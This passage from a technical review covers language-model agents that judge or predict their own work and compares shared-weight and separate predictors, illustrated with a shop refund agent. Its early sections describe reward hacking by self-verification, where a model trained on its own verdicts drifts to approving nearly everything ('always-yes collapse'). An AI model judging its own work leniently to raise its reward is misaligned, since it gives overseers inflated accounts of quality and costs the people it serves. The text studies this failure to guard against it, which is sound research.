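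Training a network for one job can thus make it worse at the other, even when each job has its own correct answers. A different problem arises when the model's own verdicts replace those answers. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) studied this with Command R7B, the model family used in DyMo, on prompts with several explicit requirements, such as exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". Another model first turned each prompt into a checklist. Command R7B then wrote a response and judged it against each item, and its reward rose with the share of items it judged satisfied.

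With a separate judge, the reward $R_\phi(x, y)$ for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ depends on parameters $\phi$ that the update doesn't touch. The gradient of the expected reward is then

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\bigl[R_\phi(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr].$$

The writer can raise its reward only by producing more of the responses that the judge already rates highly. If writer and judge share their parameters, so that $\phi = \theta$, the product rule adds a term:

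$$\nabla_\theta J = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[R_\theta(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr]}_{\text{write responses that score well}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(x,y)\bigr]}_{\text{score existing responses higher}}.$$

Nothing in the objective favours better writing over softer judging. Dash and colleagues call this gradient coupling.

Judging more leniently can also be the easier way to raise the reward. Suppose 60% of our agent's refund drafts are right, and it approves 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Its average reward, which is the share of drafts it approves, is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.62$. If it learns to get 70% of its drafts right, the reward rises to 0.69. If it instead approves half of its wrong drafts, the reward rises to 0.74, but the shop loses more money.

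Training programs often treat the reward as a fixed number, which removes the added term. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because an update $\Delta\theta$ meant to improve the writing still changes the judge's verdict by roughly $\nabla_\theta R_\theta(x,y) \cdot \Delta\theta$. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) measured this side effect in a network that both creates images and judges whether they match the prompt. They blocked the reward gradient in every run and tested the judge repeatedly on the same pairs of good and bad images. The judge's AUROC stayed at 0.812 when its weights were frozen, but fell to 0.630 when it shared weights with the image generator.

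### The drift towards constant approval

When Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B on its own verdicts without safeguards, its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test graded by fixed rules, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. They attribute the fall to "always-yes collapse", in which the model approves nearly every item on every checklist. With GRPO, the training method they used, a model that does this also stops learning to write, because all its responses to a prompt earn the same reward.

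A poor judge isn't enough to explain the fall. When Dash and colleagues used the original Command R7B as a fixed judge for 200 steps, the model learned nothing useful from the judge's verdicts, but its score stayed at 73.8%.

They added several safeguards to the shared model. For each checklist item, it gives several verdicts instead of one, which reduces random error. It also trains as a judge on examples with known answers and on its own recent responses. For those responses, its own verdicts serve as the answers: an item counts as satisfied if at least 75% of the verdicts were "yes" and as failed if at most 37.5% were, and the training leaves out the items in between. Finally, a penalty lowers the rate of "yes" verdicts on selected items from responses that failed the checklist as a whole. The complete objective is

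$$J = J_{\text{write}} + \lambda_v J_{\text{judge}} - \lambda_p J_{\text{yes}}.$$

The penalty comes from asking how a judge should change so that a writer trained on its verdicts would produce good responses. Under a standard formula for the best such writer, the gradient is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{good responses}}\bigl[\nabla R\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{writer's responses}}\bigl[\nabla R\bigr].$$

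The judge should therefore raise its scores for responses known to be good and lower them for the writer's current responses. Lowering the scores of all the writer's responses would also penalize real successes, so Dash and colleagues do this only where the model gave at least one "yes" on a response that failed overall.

| Training on its own verdicts, 100 steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.89% |
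| Known answers, 3 verdicts per item, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.77% |
| The same, penalty weight 0.1 | 75.56% |
| With its own recent responses added | 76.27% |
| The same, 8 verdicts per item | 77.02% |

With the safeguards, the score rose by about three points instead of falling. Each step in the table adds less than a point on a test of 541 prompts, so it is unclear how much any one safeguard contributes. These runs lasted only 100 training steps, compared with 400 for the run that collapsed, so they don't show whether the model would remain stable for longer. With a separate judge, GPT-OSS-20B, the score reached 82.4% after 200 steps. The stabilised method still needs some labelled examples.

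### What real observations can anchor

An agent that predicts tool responses has an advantage over one that grades its own answers, because the environment supplies the actual response to check against. A model that always forecast success would lose reward whenever a call returned an error. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that reliable checks exist only where something like program execution or a formal proof determines the result, and that model judges and human raters fail if a model is trained against them hard enough.

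But a real observation corrects only the model's forecast of that observation. When the payment system returns "succeeded" for a refund of 12000 cents, that result doesn't correct the model's judgement that €120 was the right amount. If the shop then uses that judgement as the reward for writing refunds, it is again rewarding the model for approving its own work.

Tool results also become a weaker training signal for predicting errors as the agent improves. When only one call in a hundred returns an error, a model that always predicts success is right 99% of the time, and the few errors have little influence on training unless developers give them extra weight. A gate that blocks every call the model expects to fail creates a different gap in the data. Calls it wrongly allows can still return errors that expose the mistake, but developers never learn what the blocked calls would have returned,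 so they can't correct the model when it wrongly predicts failure.

If the same model chooses an action and earns a reward for predicting its result, it can choose actions with predictable results, even when its observations are perfectly accurate. This may have happened to Wang's ALFWorld agents, which learned to predict almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. WMLLM limits this incentive by basing only a fifth of the reward on prediction accuracy and the rest on the molecule's real quality.

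The shop therefore needs outside evidence about whether refunds were owed, though perhaps not for every refund. Chen and Pan froze their image judge after a short warm-up and had outside models score one image in sixteen, chosen mainly from those on which the shared judge's verdicts had drifted most. The resulting generator did better on two benchmarks than one trained with outside scores for every image. Staff could similarly audit mainly the refunds on which the model's current verdict differs most from an older copy's.

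Those audits are useful only if they are independent. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), which studies agents that store overrated records of their own work, requires that a corrective check track real usefulness and that its errors be largely unrelated to the inflation. Staff who see the model's approval before they decide may repeat its mistakes, so they should judge the refund from the complaint and the order alone.

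## Does separating the predictor from the actor help?

The shop could also use a second network to make the predictions. Training one network then can't damage the other, and the predictor might not share the actor's false assumptions, although the two networks can still make the same mistakes.

In their survey of text-based world models, Li and colleagues describe this choice as a trade-off. If the actor and the predictor share weights, both represent the environment in the same way, and the operator runs only one model. The actor can also use what the network has learned about results without making a separate prediction. But errors in the predictions then affect the actor's training, and predicting and acting compete for the network's capacity, often without anyone noticing.

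Separate models avoid both problems, but the shop then pays to run two models, and the actor has to interpret states in the predictor's format. If the predictor forecasts a refund of "45" in euros but the actor expects cents, the actor will read a correct forecast as 45 cents and may change a refund that was already right.

Li and colleagues consider neither approach better in general. They favour sharing when only one agent will use the predictions, and separation when developers want to test the predictor or reuse it with other agents.

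### Evidence on each cost

*Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) introduces DWELL, a system for agents that act from images, in which the predictor and actor use the same internal vectors. In one experiment, the researchers created a mismatch by giving the predictor its own vectors and training a small adapter to translate them for the actor. They left everything else unchanged. Performance fell in all three environments, most of all on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The loss may be smaller for agents that exchange text, which any language model can read without an adapter.

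The evidence that the two aims compete for capacity is less direct. In *Multi²* (2026), using a separate adapter for each role worked better than sharing one adapter on every benchmark. But those roles are levels in a hierarchy of agents rather than an actor and a predictor, and separate adapters usually add trainable weights. In contrast, *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* found that the two kinds of training mostly affect different outputs of the network, which should limit the competition.

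Prediction errors may also do less harm to a model that both predicts and acts than the survey's argument implies. When Che and colleagues trained an agent to predict the wrong observations, it completed nearly as many household tasks as one trained to predict the right ones.

A separate predictor can also become outdated. *CoMAP* (2026) describes a method that keeps training a world model as the agent improves. When the researchers froze the world model after its initial training, its score for tracking the environment's state fell by 26.9% with a 4-billion-parameter model and 29.1% with an 8-billion-parameter model. The frozen version also had less training, which could explain some of the drop. But an improving agent reaches situations that earlier versions never reached, so the shop would probably have to update its predictor whenever it updated its agent.

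### A fresh instance of the same model

The mildest form of separation keeps the weights and changes only what the checker sees. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, compared several such arrangements on 31 mathematics problems with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In half of the trials, a hidden program tried to replace one correct tool result with a plausible wrong one. The agents worked under one of four policies:

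- With no check, the agent solved the problem and submitted its answer.
- With required reconsideration, the software returned the first answer and told the agent to check its work in the same conversation.
- With an optional fresh review, the agent could send a tool's result to a new instance of the model, which saw the problem but not the agent's reasoning.
- With an optional check by another operation, the agent could test a result in a different way, for example by substituting a solution back into the equation.

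The table gives the percentage of correct answers. False distrust is the percentage of trials with working tools in which the agent rejected a correct result.

| Policy | Haiku, wrong result | Sonnet, wrong result | Haiku, working tools | Sonnet, working tools | False distrust, each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 72.4 | 81.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | not applicable |
| Required reconsideration | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 3.2 |
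| Optional fresh review | 79.3 | 80.0 | 96.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Optional different operation | 79.3 | 84.6 | 96.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

Reconsideration in the same conversation did best, though each model raised one false alarm in 31 trials. The mistake came from the tool rather than the model, so this result need not contradict the evidence that models judge their own actions more leniently in the same conversation.

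Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi warn that they compared whole policies, not the quality of the checkers. The agents called the fresh reviewer in only 7 of 54 trials with a wrong result, and ended with the correct answer each time. They used the other optional check in 19 of 55 trials and were right in 18. The agents may have chosen to check when the error was easiest to see, so the reviewer might do worse if the software called it every time. When the agents with optional checks did no checking of any kind, they were right in only 12 of 31 trials.

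Agents under the required policy also had an easier task than they would with a broken tool, because the hidden program changed at most one result per trial. An agent could get the true value by repeating the same call, as happened in 11 of the 55 trials with required reconsideration. The shop's agent can safely repeat a request for an order's balance, but not a refund.

Even a reviewer that always runs may add little if it has no new evidence. *Vestrum* (2026) searches for better designs of the software around an agent, and its development record includes a reviewer that ran as a separate model call on finished work. The reviewer didn't change the result of any required hidden test, caused one new failure and cost 2.1 times as much. In another trial, a reviewer used tools to run test cases. The work then passed 13 to 15 of 15 checks on one task, compared with 11 without the reviewer. On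 six other tasks, the difference was within the noise.

### A second network that warns of pitfalls

Many companies use an actor that they can't retrain because its developer keeps the weights private. In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a separate predictor, based on Qwen3.5-27B, to advise Claude Sonnet 4.5. At each step, Claude proposes an action. The predictor reads the history and the proposal, and either outputs a marker that lets the action through or describes the failure it predicts and how to avoid it. After a warning, Claude can keep its action or choose another.

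To create training data, the researchers ran Claude three times on each practice task. Claude, in a separate role, then compared failed and successful runs, marked the steps where the failures began and wrote a warning for each. The researchers first trained the predictor to reproduce these warnings, then rewarded it whenever Claude completed a task with its help.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that Claude completed, averaged over three runs.

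| Help for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ScienceWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 72.7 |
| Predicted next observation | 58.5 | 73.1 |
| Predicted course of the whole remaining task | 65.6 | 71.1 |
| Predicted course up to the next subgoal | 67.6 | 74.3 |
| Record of a similar solved task | 70.2 | 73.3 |
| Warnings about pitfalls | 71.4 | 75.0 |
| The same, with the second stage of training | 78.9 | 80.4 |

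Forecasts of the next observation added little, which suggests that a capable actor may need something else more than an accurate forecast of a tool's response. A single response often doesn't show that the agent is on the wrong path. Forecasts of the whole task covered more steps but lowered success on WebArena-Lite, perhaps because errors accumulate over a long forecast.

On ScienceWorld, much of the gain could come from information about the environment rather than prediction. Showing Claude the record of one similar task raised success by almost 16 points without any predictor. Before the second stage of training, the warnings added only about one more point.

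In a pilot study by Wang and colleagues, 77% of the forecasts that led Claude to change its action contained a warning about a pitfall, compared with 29% of those it ignored. The researchers then passed on only the forecasts that contained a warning. On ScienceWorld, this kept most of the benefit, with a success rate of 65.2%. On WebArena-Lite, the success rate was 72.9%, hardly more than the 72.7% without a predictor.

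The predictor also intervened too rarely unless its training data was balanced. Most steps in the original data needed no warning, and a predictor trained on that mix intervened in only 3.2% of steps on ScienceWorld. Training on equal numbers of steps with and without warnings raised this to 26.4% and increased the success rate from 67.2% to 72.3%.

The trained predictor improved other actors, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5, without further training. This supports the survey's point that one separate predictor can work with many agents, at least in an environment it was trained on.

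However, the experiment doesn't show that separation itself helped. Claude never had to predict pitfalls for itself, with or without comparable training, so the gain may come from the training rather than the second network. Each warning also gave Claude another chance to choose an action, which may account for some of the gain, as with a gate.

### One predictor for many decisions

In *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a second model for a different part of the work, learning from past cases. A language model converts each case into a vector. LimiX-2, a separate predictor trained on structured data such as tables, receives the vectors of past cases with their correct answers, along with the vector of a new case. It gives a probability for each possible answer to the new case. Neither model's weights change, so the system learns by adding cases to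 its records.

Mo and colleagues tested the same predictor with four language models on 50 benchmarks, with tasks such as deciding whether any available tool fits a request. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers for the predictor and for giving the language model the same past cases in its prompt.

| Language model | No past cases | Past cases in the prompt | Same cases, separate predictor |
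|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.6 | 60.5 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.9 | 65.0 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.0 | 78.8 | 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.5 | 41.9 | 73.8 |

The largest gains are partly due to a weak baseline, since putting past cases in the prompt made three of the four models worse. Only Qwen3.5-27B benefited from them, and for that model the separate predictor added 3.5 points. With larger sets of past cases, which would not all fit in a prompt, its accuracy rose to 84.9%.

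One test close to error detection involved judging individual steps in written reasoning about which object ends up where. About 77% of the past cases were correct steps, and 104 of the 462 new steps were wrong. With the past cases in its prompt, Qwen3.5-27B caught 42 of the wrong steps (40%). The separate predictor caught 93 (89%), with a false-alarm rate of about 4%. Language models can be biased towards the most common answer in their examples, and a check on refunds would have the same problem because most of the refunds in its records would be correct.

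When the researchers shuffled the answers among the past cases on six tasks, accuracy fell from 81% to 50%, the same as always choosing the most common answer. The predictor's accuracy therefore depended on correctly labelled cases, which the shop's payment logs don't provide.

Even with this form of separation, the predictor depends on the language model's reading of the case. If the model's vector doesn't reflect that only the lamp was broken, the predictor can't recover that fact. One predictor served several language models and many kinds of decision, but the main tests scored single answers rather than whole tasks carried out by agents. In addition, LimiX-2 predicted labels, not what a tool would return.

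### When an agent may rely on a prediction

A separate predictor still makes mistakes, so the agent needs a rule for when to follow it. In *Dual-Frontier*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that overall accuracy is a poor basis for that rule. A tiny prediction error can make the worse of two almost equally good actions look better, and a large error about something irrelevant doesn't affect the choice.

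Their rule compares the action that the agent would take anyway with a candidate proposed using the world model. The agent switches to the candidate only if

$$S - B - \xi > 0.$$

Here $S$ is the candidate's predicted advantage, $B$ is a limit on how far the world model's errors could distort that advantage, and $\xi$ allows for random error in estimating $S$. Suppose our agent drafts a refund of 12000 and the candidate is 4500, with $S = 0.8$, $B = 0.3$ and $\xi = 0.24$. The margin is 0.26, so the agent switches. If $B$ were 0.7, the agent would keep its draft, and the software would look for more evidence about the world model.

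The developers set $B$ using past requests with known right answers. For each one, they calculate the error $e_j$ in the predicted advantage and subtract a rough uncertainty score $u_j$ that is available before the answer is known. They then take the $k$th smallest of the $n$ differences, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. With 99 past requests and $\alpha = 5\%$, this is the 95th smallest. For a new request, $B$ is this difference plus the request's uncertainty score, or zero if the sum is negative.

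In the tool experiments, $S$ is the average of $L$ scores between −1 and 1, and

$$\xi = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{L}}.$$

With $\delta = 5\%$, ten scores give $\xi = 0.77$, so only a candidate with a very large predicted advantage could pass. With 100 scores, $\xi$ falls to 0.24, but the world model needs ten times as much computation.

If new requests resemble the past ones, the chance that the agent switches to a candidate that is no better is at most $\alpha + \delta$. This chance is calculated over all requests, not just those where the agent switches. With $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, up to 100 in 1,000 requests could end in a useless or harmful switch. If the agent switched on only 200 of those requests, up to half of its switches could be useless or harmful.

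Zhu and colleagues also prove that if an agent applies the rule at every step and the limits on error hold in every state it can reach, its expected total reward is at least as high as without the world model. This guarantee is relative to the agent's original behaviour, which may itself be wrong. If the shop's fallback is the drafted refund of 12000, rejecting a doubtful correction still sends €120 to the customer. The shop would do better to compare each automatic refund with handing the case to a person.

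Zhu and colleagues prove that even when an agent has a separate world model, records of ordinary use can be insufficient to show whether the model or the decision rule caused a mistake, and therefore which one to retrain. They construct worlds in which identical records fit both a bad decision rule and a bad forecast, because the difference lies in an action that the agent never tried. In 400 simulated pairs of such worlds, guesses based on the records identified the cause correctly 50.25% of the time. Testing the untried action raised this to 100%.

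Their other simulations used worlds with 16 states and four actions. Following every forecast of an improvement did harm in 5.10% of 11,520 requests, and the rule reduced this to 0.30%. The evidence needed to approve a switch grew with the inverse square of the true advantage, so halving the advantage quadrupled the evidence needed. With little evidence, the strictest version of the rule sometimes approved no switches.

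The researchers then tested the rule on tool calls by Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, using a separate model, Qwen-AgentWorld, as the world model. Besides predicting consequences, Qwen-AgentWorld wrote a replacement for each call, so it did some of the acting too. They report that the rule raised Llama's success rate on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, from 69.1% to 78.1%.

That result conflicts with their other figures. Only 22.5% of the replacements were correct. The rule accepted 55.6% of all replacements and kept Llama's own calls for the other 44.4% of requests. Even if all of those calls were right and the rule accepted every correct replacement, success could not exceed 66.9%. The same calculation gives a limit of 68.3% for Qwen3-8B, but the reported figure is 79.4%. Another rule accepted 99.5% of Llama's replacements, so it could score at most half a point higher than accepting all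 of them, but the reported difference is 12.6 points. The theory and the simulations don't depend on these figures, but the reported gains on real tool calls can't be relied on until the researchers explain the conflict.

### The missing comparison

To isolate the effect of separation, researchers would have to give the same actor the same tasks and computing budget, once with a predictor that shares the actor's weights and once with a separate predictor of equal accuracy. No such study is known. Zhao and colleagues swapped predictors behind the same gate but didn't match their accuracy.

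The two predictors should be equally accurate on calls written by other agents. Any gap between them on the actor's own calls would then measure how much accuracy a predictor loses by sharing the actor's weights. Matching them on the actor's own calls would remove the effect the experiment is meant to find. Both should also judge each call in a fresh conversation, because a predictor's leniency towards an action in its own conversation could look like an effect of shared weights.

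The closest result comes from *RubricRefine* (2026), a method in which a checker writes a list of criteria for a task, scores the actor's draft against them and suggests repairs before anything runs. GPT-4.1 was the actor, tested on the tool-use benchmark M3ToolEval. The success rate was 85.2% over ten trials when GPT-4.1 was also the checker, and 86.1% over three trials when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the checker with the same prompts and repair limits.

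The difference is well within the noise, with a rough 95% interval from about 4 points worse to 5 points better with Claude. The researchers conclude that the method doesn't need the same model in both roles, but they leave open whether other pairs would show shared errors. They also didn't match the two checkers' accuracy on other models' work, so GPT-4.1 could have been the better checker overall but missed more of its own errors, hiding any difference. Neither checker had to predict what a tool call would return.
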